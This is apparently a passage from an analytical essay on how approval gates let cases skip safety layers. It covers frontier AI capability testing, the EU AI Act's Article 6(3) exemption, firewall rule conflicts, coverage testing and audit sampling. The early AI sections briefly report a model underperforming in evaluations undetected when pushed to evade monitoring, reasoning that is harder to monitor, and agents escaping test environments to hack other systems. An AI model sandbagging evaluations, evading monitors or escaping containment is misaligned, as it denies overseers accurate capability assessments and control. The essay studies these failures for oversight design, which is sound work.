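The argument for asking about capability first depends on getting a true answer, and tests are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. If a model fails a dangerous task, a more skilful user might still succeed with it. OpenAI accepts this in its framework, where it treats any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use.

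The gap can arise from ordinary oversights. In the public history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some early evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or letting the model reason step by step. The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. By February 2026 it was finding it increasingly hard to rule out one AI research threshold with confidence, and the necessary assessments were more subjective than it would have liked.

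A model might also hide an ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform in evaluations undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. These results came largely from tests where testers told the model to evade, so they are not evidence that Astra hid anything in its capability tests. But they make a low score less reassuring.

A mistaken "no" does more damage at the start of a gate than a single weak safeguard does later. Suppose a capability test misses one dangerous model in ten. Suppose also that an unprotected dangerous model always leads to harm, while the safeguards fail to prevent it one time in 100. If only the models that the test identifies get safeguards, the chance of harm from a dangerous model is

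0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109,

or about 11%, compared with 1% if every model had them. Making the safeguards ten times as reliable would only reduce the 10.9% to 10.1%. The capability test therefore has the same effect as the shared power supply, because one failure removes all the layers behind it.

The example exaggerates the problem for companies that keep some safeguards on every model, and it leaves out what universal safeguards would cost. Still, it shows why a developer that asks about capability first should spend heavily on the test and shouldn't treat an uncertain result as a "no".

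OpenAI applied that principle to Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. It tightened security and monitoring at once, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold. According to its governance framework, OpenAI has treated other models the same way when it could not rule out that they had crossed a new threshold. During the launch of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic similarly committed to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable frontier model, instead of relying only on its judgement about the threshold.

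The Astra case also shows how much can depend on when a company makes a decision. For a Critical model, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI says it stopped only some frontier training, for two weeks after a security incident, while smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. It restarted one large training run on 28 August. By the time it formally called Astra Critical, it had already judged the safeguards sufficient. This doesn't establish a breach, because the duty to halt starts when a model reaches the threshold and ends once the company has specified those safeguards. But a company that decides when each of these happens can satisfy such a rule without ever halting completely.

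Once Astra had crossed the threshold, OpenAI had to examine its safeguards, and the results were mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and later detection back up those refusals. Astra also respected security restrictions more reliably, but its reasoning was harder to monitor because it was better at controlling what it wrote there.

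OpenAI disclosed that decline and regards monitoring as an additional layer behind alignment. Its test for release is whether the safeguards together "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so an improvement in one layer may make up for a loss in another. The proposed SAGE rule would not allow this if the weaker layer fell below its own limit. OpenAI's approach is reasonable if the company knows how strong the better layer is and whether the two fail together. Separate scores for refusals, alignment and monitoring do not show whether the layers fail together.

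### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the safety report that normally accompanies its models. A spokesperson explained that it was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI also said GPT-4.1 outperformed some of its existing models on certain tests, especially in programming.

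The second version of the Preparedness Framework is dated the next day. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* describes those models' launch as the first under version 2, so GPT-4.1 came out under the original framework (OpenAI, 2023). Its release therefore doesn't test the current scope question, which also uses the word "frontier". Version 2 covers "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to release, and gives o1 and o3 as examples.

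A missing system card doesn't show how much testing was done. OpenAI could have tested GPT-4.1 thoroughly and published nothing, or it could have tested very little, and the spokesperson's statement is consistent with both. Establishing a bypass failure would take internal records showing that a required layer was not examined.

The statement reveals a weakness in "frontier" as a screening question. A model can be behind the best models overall but ahead in one skill, and a particular harm may need only that skill. An attacker who wants help with malicious code cares about the model's programming ability, whatever its average score. Comparing the new model with earlier ones in each area the company tracks would be safer. OpenAI could also publish a short record for each model it considers outside the frontier, listing the tests it ran and the reason for the exemption. Readers could then dispute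 the reason, which is difficult when the only evidence they have is a label.

### Use and testing before release

Testers have to run a model, often with its refusals removed, to find out how dangerous it is. The test can therefore cause harm before the developer considers safeguards for release. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases in which AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

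OpenAI later tested its existing protections and believes that the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented its own incident. If so, the company had a working layer of protection but had not applied it to the test. Anthropic now rates misalignment risk "low" rather than "very low", citing greater uncertainty after the incident disclosures.

The release rules do cover some internal use. OpenAI's framework applies to internal agents that substantially advance the capability frontier. A model with High capability in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, and one with Critical capability needs safeguards during development. But these requirements depend largely on first establishing what the model can do, and running the tests may be the dangerous step. The company may also apply the framework at a checkpoint during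 development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk, but this helps only if the forecast is right.

Anthropic's rule for internal models has a similar gap in timing. When the company determines that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Its Risk Reports must also cover past decisions to use such models internally between reports. This creates a useful record, but staff may already be using the model when the analysis is published. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions, so there may well be an earlier check on internal use, which the reports describe only afterwards.

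A developer can close the gap by asking about containment before capability. Is the test environment cut off from the internet? Who can stop the test, and how quickly? The developer needs the answers even if the model turns out to be harmless, because nobody knows yet whether it will.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes more urgent work on monitoring, alignment and containment at all stages of training. For Astra and similar models, the company introduced stricter isolation and an alignment evaluation that can block a model before internal use. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment, beginning with isolated environments for models under research. Isolation has to come first because even an alignment evaluation requires running a model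 that nobody has yet shown to be safe.

### Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act

Lawmakers use early exits too. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists uses of AI that normally count as high-risk, including some in hiring, education, credit and policing. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and ensure the system is suitably accurate and secure.

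Article 6(3) lets a provider decide that a listed system is not high-risk after all. The system must pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The exemption applies where the system is intended to do at least one of these things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of something a person has already completed
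- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that is relevant to a listed use

The one exception is a system that profiles people, which is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their performance at work or their behaviour.

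Software that sorts job applications into folders by vacancy performs a narrow procedural task, so its provider could probably claim the exemption. If a new version also predicts how reliable each applicant will be, it profiles people and is high-risk. A company form that began with "Does the system perform a narrow procedural task?" and stopped at "yes" would wrongly exempt the new version, because it still sorts applications. The law doesn't have this fault because the profiling exception overrides all four conditions. The company can avoid it by asking about profiling first.

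A program that summarises case files for an official meets the condition about preparatory tasks, but if it leaves out the evidence in someone's favour, it may determine the result. The requirement that a system must not materially influence decisions should keep such a program from being exempt. However, the article can also be read as exempting any system that meets one of the four conditions. A provider who reads it that way might never ask how much officials rely on the summaries, and would then skip the duty to make human oversight possible in a case that needs it.

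A provider who claims the exemption must document the assessment before putting the system on the market or into service, and must give the document to national authorities on request. This is stricter in one respect than the American rule for nuclear plants, since 10 CFR 50.59 itself requires written evaluations only for changes that are not screened out. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 also requires the provider to register an exempted system in an EU database, which helps authorities find systems whose assessments they may want to read. The European Commission proposed removing this registration requirement in November 2025.

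National authorities can re-examine a system if they have sufficient reason to think its provider classified it wrongly. They can order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid them. But nobody outside the provider has to agree with the assessment before people start using the system.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month. For the uses listed in Annex III, the duties now begin on 2 December 2027. Because they do not yet apply to anyone, there is no enforcement record to show how often companies wrongly claim the exemption.

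## How to audit a gate for skipped layers

An auditor doesn't need an enforcement record, or an accident, to find out whether a gate lets cases skip a layer. The fault is in the questions, so it shows up when somebody writes them all down and follows each answer to its end. The work has five steps:

1. Write down the gate as people actually use it.
2. List every release path.
3. Draw a table with a row for each release path and a column for each required layer. Fill a cell only if the path includes a question about that layer and a bad answer would stop the approval.
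4. Mark every empty cell.
5. For each empty cell, find the answer that skipped the layer. Ask who may give that answer, on what evidence, and whether the evidence proves that the layer is unnecessary.

Writing down the gate is harder than it sounds because the official form rarely covers all of it. EFCOG's *Best Practices in Process Monitoring Reviews and Assessments*, a guide from a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, covers audits of the unreviewed safety question process. One audit plan tells auditors to read every safety bulletin from the period under review, because the department had found one that changed the process. Other plans have auditors sit in on the meetings where staff approve work permits, and check even lesson plans for conflicting instructions.

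Auditors also need to include decisions made before anyone opens the form. According to *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024), some programmers count a decision only where a program branches. This makes their testing less thorough, because a program can work out the answer earlier and only act on it at the branch. Similarly, if a manager labels an update "minor" before the review starts, auditors need to treat that label as the gate's first decision.

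### A form with five questions

Suppose the school's form for the lake trip has grown over the years and now looks like this:

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the same trip go ahead last year without an accident? | Approve | Question 2 |
| 2. Is the water at the jetty less than a metre deep? | Question 5 | Question 3 |
| 3. Is there a sound life jacket for every child? | Question 4 | Refuse |
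| 4. Will a rescue boat be on the water? | Question 5 | Refuse |
| 5. Will a first-aider go on the trip? | Approve | Refuse |

The printed form has three release paths. But an auditor who reads last term's completed forms finds that teachers often wrote "to be confirmed" beside the rescue boat, and that the school office treated this as a yes. That makes a fourth path. With three required layers, the table has 12 cells:

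| Release path | Life jackets | Rescue boat | First-aider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip last year | EMPTY | EMPTY | EMPTY |
| No safe trip last year, shallow jetty | EMPTY | EMPTY | Question 5 |
| No safe trip last year, deep jetty, boat to be confirmed | Question 3 | EMPTY | Question 5 |
| No safe trip last year, deep jetty, boat confirmed | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 |

Half the cells are empty, and only the last path covers all three layers. Three answers cause all the gaps, and none of them proves that a layer is unnecessary. The organising teacher answers question 1 from memory, and a lucky trip last year is not evidence about this year's jackets. The same teacher can answer question 2 without measuring anything, and the jetty is the wrong place to measure. Nobody is responsible for following up on the third answer, "to be confirmed".

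The first question on the repaired form is whether the children can reach water above their knees. Only the canoeing instructor may answer no, and the instructor must attach depths measured that season. If the answer is no, the trip goes straight to the question about the first-aider. Otherwise, the trip needs a yes for life jackets, rescue boat and first-aider, in that order, and anything except a yes stops it.

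| Release path | Life jackets | Rescue boat | First-aider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee-deep water only | Exempt, on the instructor's measurements | Exempt, on the instructor's measurements | Question 4 |
| All other trips | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |

The new form drops the question about last year, because its only possible effect was to let layers be skipped. This makes more work for the school, which now has to count jackets and book a boat even for trips it has made many times. The exempt cells are now the weakest part of the gate, since they depend on one person's measurements.

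### Gates with too many paths to list

A table works for four paths, but a gate with ten yes-or-no questions, each leading to the next whatever the answer, can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 release paths. Instead of listing them all, an auditor can check one layer at a time. The auditor crosses out every question that examines the layer, along with any exemption that properly justifies leaving it out, then sees whether the remaining arrows still lead from the start to "approve". If they do, at least one path skips the layer. Checking five layers this way takes five searches, however many paths the gate has.

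Crossing out the life-jacket question on the school's old form leaves the route through "safe trip last year" open. On the new form, no route remains after crossing out both that question and the instructor's exemption. The search can raise false alarms, because a route on paper may combine answers that could never occur together in a real case, so someone has to check each route it finds.

### Firewall rules that never take effect

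Network engineers have automated a related search. A firewall decides which packets of data may enter or leave a network. It compares each packet with an ordered list of rules and applies the first one that matches, just as the first matching question settles a case on the trip form. Al-Shaer and Hamed (2004), in *Discovery of policy anomalies in distributed firewalls*, set out to identify every kind of conflict that such lists can contain.

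These are four of their conflicts, as Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues define them in *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies* (2005), with examples from a school:

| Conflict | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | An earlier rule with the opposite action matches everything that a later rule matches, so the later rule never takes effect | "Approve all lake trips", then "refuse lake trips without jackets" |
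| Correlation | Two rules with opposite actions each match some, but not all, of the other's cases | "Approve if the jetty is shallow", then "refuse if there are too few jackets" |
| Generalisation | A later rule with the opposite action matches all of an earlier rule's cases and more | "Approve trips run by the canoe club", then "refuse all trips on water" |
| Redundancy | A rule repeats another's action on the same cases, so removing it changes nothing | "Refuse trips without jackets", written twice |

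Their software arranges the rules as a tree. Each level stands for one property of a packet, such as its source or destination, and each path from root to leaf stands for one rule. Rules whose paths coincide may conflict. The software first splits rules that partly overlap, so that it can compare like with like. Someone auditing a gate may have to split categories such as "small change" and "change to a filter" in the same way, because one change can be both.

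The school's original fault, approving a shallow jetty before counting jackets, is a correlation. The life-jacket question is shadowed for trips with a shallow jetty but still works for other trips, so a search for rules that *never* take effect would miss it. Al-Shaer and colleagues class shadowing as an error, but correlation and generalisation only as warnings, because administrators often write exceptions on purpose. Software can't tell from the rules alone whether an exception is wise, so somebody still has to ask who grants it and on what evidence.

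They also compare firewalls in series, where two lists that are each sound can still conflict. Many organisations have gates in series too, and a department may skip a question because it expects the head office to ask it. The auditor should then follow each path through both gates before deciding whether to fill a cell.

Expertise doesn't prevent these faults. Hu and Ahn (2012) note that Al-Shaer and Hamed found anomalies in their own firewall policies, which several administrators had maintained, nine of them experts. One reason is the number of rules. Wool (2004), in *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*, examined 37 working rule lists from companies and other organisations. The average list had 144 rules, which makes 144 × 143 ÷ 2 = 10,296 pairs to compare. The longest, with 2,671 rules, has more than 3.5 million pairs.

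Wool looked for 12 well-known mistakes. Nine of them appeared in more than half of the firewalls, and only one firewall had as few as a single mistake. Almost 80% let any kind of service in from outside, which he calls a gross mistake. More complicated lists tended to have more mistakes. He measured complexity by adding the number of rules, the number of named network objects and the number of pairs of connections, and found that

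expected mistakes ≈ ln(complexity) + 1.5.

A list with a complexity of 100 would have about six mistakes, and one with a complexity of 1,000 would have about eight. Every list with three mistakes or fewer had a complexity below 100, but some lists that small were also poor.

The sample was small, and its configurations were probably worse than average because they came from organisations that were paying for an audit. None of the 12 mistakes was a shadowed rule. The survey is therefore evidence that people manage long lists of rules badly, but it doesn't measure how often rule order causes the mistakes. *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2010), a larger survey, covered products from two suppliers and again found poor configurations and a link with complexity.

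### Showing that each answer matters

Aircraft software testers use a measure called modified condition/decision coverage to check that each condition can take effect. A condition is a single statement that is true or false, and a decision combines conditions into one outcome. Full coverage requires tests showing, for every condition, that changing it can change the outcome by itself. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues explain in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (2001) that the aviation standard DO-178B requires this coverage for its most critical class of software. The US Federal Aviation Administration recognises the next edition, DO-178C, as one acceptable way to show compliance, though not the only one, in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017).

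For the decision "A or B", three tests are enough: only A true, only B true, and neither true. A weaker measure requires only that the decision be true once and false once, so a tester could stop after "only A true" and "neither true". A program that never checked B would pass both tests.

In general, a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests to meet the coverage measure, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. Two decisions in software from five aircraft systems had at least 36 conditions. At 100 tests per second, trying every combination of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years, while as few as 37 tests could meet the coverage measure.

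The school's old form has five conditions, so six tests can achieve full coverage, leaving aside "to be confirmed":

| Test | Safe trip last year | Shallow jetty | Enough jackets | Boat | First-aider | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Approve |
| 2 | No | No | **No** | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | **No** | Yes | Refuse |
| 4 | No | No | Yes | Yes | **No** | Refuse |
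| 5 | No | **Yes** | No | Yes | Yes | Approve |
| 6 | **Yes** | No | No | Yes | Yes | Approve |

Tests 2, 3 and 4 each differ from test 1 in one condition, and tests 5 and 6 each differ from test 2 in one. Every condition has changed the outcome by itself, so coverage is complete. But in tests 5 and 6, the gate approves trips with too few life jackets.

The measure misses this because it only detects whether a layer matters in *some* case. In a safety gate, the layer must matter in *every* case the gate approves, unless there is a sound exemption. An auditor can check this by taking each combination of answers that leads to approval, removing one required layer at a time, and confirming that the gate refuses every time. Only the repaired form passes this test; the old one fails.

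Catching the errors in tests 5 and 6 also depends on where the auditor gets the expected results. An auditor who takes them from the form will mark both approvals as correct. Hayhurst and colleagues warn against this habit in software, where testers tend to treat the program's own output as the right answer. They want tests based on the requirements. Here the requirement is three layers on every trip in deep water, so both approvals are wrong.

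Many programs also skip the second part of "A or B" when the first part is true. *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (Kvalsvik, 2025) describes a widely used set of programming tools that can now record which conditions affected the outcome on each run. The tools don't count a condition that the program never evaluated, or one that it evaluated but a later condition made irrelevant.

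An organisation could keep the same record for its gate, noting for each approval which questions somebody asked and which answers determined the result. This would reveal cases where somebody checked a layer but the answer made no difference, which is a different fault from a bypass failure. For example, a reviewer may count the jackets and find too few, then approve the trip anyway because the answer to a later question, "Is there a strong swimmer on the staff?", is yes. The audit table should therefore have a filled cell only where a bad answer stops the approval.

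An auditor should also check that a "no" actually stops the activity. If the answer about life jackets is "no", the coach has to stay in the car park. *EQ-Robin* (2025), a paper on generating coverage tests, points out that nominal coverage may be insufficient if nobody can observe a condition's effect at the point in the program where it matters.

*A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, reports that many aviation developers surveyed thought this kind of coverage was difficult and exorbitantly expensive. That objection is weaker for a gate with five or even 20 questions, where one person can work through the tests on paper.

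### Trial submissions

Reading a form shows what it permits, but the people who use it may apply it more or less strictly than it is written. To test the gate in practice, the auditor submits a made-up case that lacks one protective layer but is otherwise in order, and sees whether it gets through.

For the school's old form, 12 submissions would cover each layer on each path. If all the answers are honest, the table predicts six approvals and six refusals. An unexpected refusal is useful because it means somebody is asking a good question that isn't on the form and will be lost when that person leaves. A submission with a false answer instead tests whether anyone checks the answers.

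The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, has used false submissions to test a gate in medical research. An institutional review board has to judge whether a device's risks are reasonable before researchers try it on people. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how GAO investigators invented a device to help women heal after surgery. It had fake specifications and resembled several official examples of significant-risk devices. The investigators submitted it to three independent boards.

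One board approved the trial unanimously after minor edits. The investigators had claimed that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared the device for sale, and the board didn't check. A search of the agency's online database would have found no clearance. The board wrote in its minutes that the device was "probably very safe". The other two boards rejected the trial. One asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the application, and a member of the other called it the riskiest thing they had seen there.

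The claim about clearance may have led reviewers to stop checking early, but the trial can't establish that because the application had many faults at once. For the same reason, nobody can tell which check led two of the boards to reject it. Removing one layer at a time would have given clearer answers. The investigators also chose boards with light paperwork, so the one-third failure rate is not an estimate for boards in general.

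A second GAO trial, of an energy-efficiency label, shows more about evidence. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that investigators submitted 20 fictitious products and obtained certification for 15, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. The programme rejected two and did not answer the other three. It required independent verification for only four of the 20. That requirement worked in two cases, where the programme itself chose the verifying firm. In another, the investigators got round it by certifying themselves that the product met a safety standard. Officials replied that they also test products already on sale, which the trial didn't examine. The programme then began to revise its certification process, according to Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement*.

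People are less consistent than forms, so one refusal proves little. Even if a gate stops five trial submissions in a row, its reviewers could still miss up to 45% of such cases, at 95% confidence, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Trial submissions also take up reviewers' time and may leave them feeling tricked. If the gate approves a trial submission, there is now a valid approval for something dangerous, so somebody senior must know about the trial beforehand and be ready to cancel the approval.

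### A second team in another order

A gentler test is to have a second team review about 30 recent approvals. The team answers every question for each approval in reverse order, ignoring the early exits, and shouldn't see the original answers.

If the second team finds a missing layer that the original reviewers never reached, the gate has let through a faulty case. If every layer is in place but the original reviewers skipped checking some, the approval is still a bypass failure. When the two teams answer the same question differently, the question may be ambiguous, or an earlier answer may have influenced a later one.

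A difference between the teams could also mean that one is more careful. To separate this from the effect of order, each team can answer half the cases in the printed order and half in reverse. The original file also has to be good enough to work from. Under EFCOG's test for this, an independent reviewer should be able to understand a decision from its documents and reach the same conclusion.

### Sampling the exempted cases

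Auditors should also sample the cases that left the gate early. One plan in EFCOG's guide sets these minimums:

| What auditors read | Minimum sample |
|---|---|
| Written evaluations, including exemptions recorded on a form | Five per evaluator |
| Procedures exempted without a form | 10% |
| Other documents exempted without a form, such as engineering changes and work orders | 15 of each type |
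| Safety bulletins | All |

The figure of 15 arose because staff could not search their records for exempted engineering changes or work orders, so auditors had to keep reading documents until they had found enough. If a gate records exemptions in a searchable field, auditors can find them directly. Under the plan, auditors also sample documents that staff had marked as outside the process altogether.

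Another audit in the guide grades its findings. If reviewers screen out a change too early, that counts as a mistake requiring correction, even when a proper evaluation would have let the change go ahead. The mistake is serious if the change needed the department's approval. This is the right way to treat a bypass failure, because the reviewers who skipped the evaluation didn't know whether the change needed approval.

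The guide's pass marks are less demanding. One review plan passes a site if at least 90% of the exempted changes in the sample were correctly exempted. In the example of 1,000 updates, staff correctly classed 95% of the 800 early exits as minor, so a typical sample would pass even though ten of the 800 lacked a required layer. A percentage threshold suits clerical errors better than missing layers. The same plan is stricter for full evaluations and fails a site if even one change went ahead without required approval.

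Random sampling is also weak at finding rare faults. If auditors choose 60 of the 800 early exits at random, the chance that they find none of the ten faulty approvals is

(740 ÷ 800) × (739 ÷ 799) × ... × (731 ÷ 791) = 0.46,

with one fraction for each faulty approval. They therefore find at least one about 54% of the time. A clean sample is only slightly reassuring. At 95% confidence, it is compatible with as many as 37 faulty approvals among the 800, a rate of nearly 5%.

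If each sampled case needs only the half-hour check of its layers, larger samples look like this:

| Early exits sampled | Hours | Chance of finding at least one faulty approval | Faulty approvals found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 54% | 0.75 |
| 206 | 103 | 95% | 2.6 |
| 800 | 400 | 100% | 10 |

A sample of 206 is a good way to discover that the gate has a problem, but correcting only the faulty approvals it finds would leave, on average, more than seven of the ten in service.

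Auditors can improve their chances of finding a fault by sampling where faults are likely. Suppose a search of the records finds that 100 of the 800 early exits touched a protective layer's files, and these 100 include eight of the ten faulty approvals. A random sample of 60 from the 100 will almost certainly include at least one faulty approval. It gives no information about the other 700 exits, so a sensible plan reserves part of the sample for them.

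Sampling individual exemptions misses two kinds of evasion. One is splitting a large change into small ones that each qualify as minor. EFCOG tells reviewers to ask whether a change is part of a bigger one, which means grouping the records by project. The other is never submitting the change, which auditors have to look for by starting from a list of work done. One self-assessment in the guide used 100 work permits from a nine-month period to check whether each physical change had entered the process.

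### What the repairs cost

Once an audit has found an empty cell, there are several ways to fill it:

| Repair | Main cost | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Require every layer on every path | A check of each layer in every case | More routine cases, which people may tick without looking |
| Count "unknown" as a stop | Delay while somebody finds the answer | Pressure to write "yes" |
| Make exemptions expire | Repeated reviews | Renewal may become a formality |
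| Require an expert to agree to each exemption | The expert's time | A queue, and reliance on one person |

The first repair is usually to count "unknown" as a stop. This takes one line on the form and affects only cases where somebody lacks information they should have. But people feel pressure to write "yes", especially the night before a trip. It helps if "unknown" puts the case on hold and gives a named person a day to find the answer, so that a teacher can admit to not knowing without having to cancel the trip.

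Requiring every layer on every path is the only one of the four that removes the bypass completely. For the company with 1,000 updates, it takes 400 hours a year and catches all ten faulty approvals. Asking an expert to agree to each "minor" label might take ten minutes per update, or 133 hours a year. But the expert would probably read the same description that misled the first reviewer, so the two judgements would not be independent. If the expert spotted seven of the ten faulty approvals, three would still go into service.

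Expert agreement is more useful where there is no quick way to check the layer, or where exemptions are as few as they were at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant.

Expiry removes exemptions that people have already granted, which the other repairs, such as a better form, leave in place. In Wool's firewall survey, a new version of the product came with safer settings that could have prevented five of the 12 mistakes, but the average number of mistakes fell only from 9.63 to 7.17. Wool thought the most likely reason was that companies kept their old rules when they upgraded an existing firewall. In his larger 2010 survey, he no longer found fewer mistakes in later versions.

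An old exemption with an expiry date must pass the new gate to be renewed. If hundreds expire in the same week, somebody will renew them in bulk, so the dates should be spread out. An exemption should also lapse when the thing it covers changes. EFCOG has reviewers check for this by asking whether somebody signed or dated the exemption again after a revision.

### Longer gates and careless answers

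The main objection to all these repairs is that they make gates longer, and people answer long forms carelessly. Some evidence supports this concern. Kutz cites an earlier GAO finding that some medical review boards spent only one or two minutes on each review, and surgical teams have ticked off checklists while nobody was listening. The firewalls with the longest and most complicated rule lists also had the most mistakes, although complicated networks may be harder to protect for other reasons.

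The objection is a good reason to keep forms short, but a short form can still cover every layer. An audit often finds questions to delete, because the coverage tests reveal questions whose answers never change the outcome and firewall analysis reveals rules that repeat others. The school's form lost a question and gained two complete rows. Reviewers can also answer "How many jackets are there, and who counted them?" faster than a vague question about whether the trip is low-risk.

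If the form has to get longer, the auditor can test whether the added length weakens review at that gate by planting the same faults in trial submissions before and after the change and comparing how many get through. If reviewers catch clearly fewer with the longer form, the critics were right about that gate, and the organisation should cut other questions or hire more reviewers. A handful of trials would reveal only a large difference.

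### Faults that an audit of questions cannot find

Comparing a gate with a list of required layers won't reveal a layer missing from the list itself. The school's repaired form has two complete rows but will still allow a trip in a thunderstorm. Similarly, Hayhurst and colleagues point out that software tests based on a program's structure cannot reveal a requirement that nobody implemented, because there is no corresponding code to test. To find a missing layer, an auditor needs a different method, such as an objective tree or a file of past accidents.

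The table can occasionally point to a hazard that the list left out. If a question on the form belongs to no column, either it is useless or it protects against such a hazard. For example, a question about the weather forecast would not fit under life jackets, a boat or a first-aider, and an auditor who asked why it was there might discover that the list omits thunderstorms.

A filled cell doesn't show that the layer works, either, or that it would survive whatever disables the layer beside it. The table also doesn't cover people who can overrule the gate. If the head can approve a trip by telephone, that call is a release path with three empty cells, and it will appear in the table only if somebody tells the auditor.
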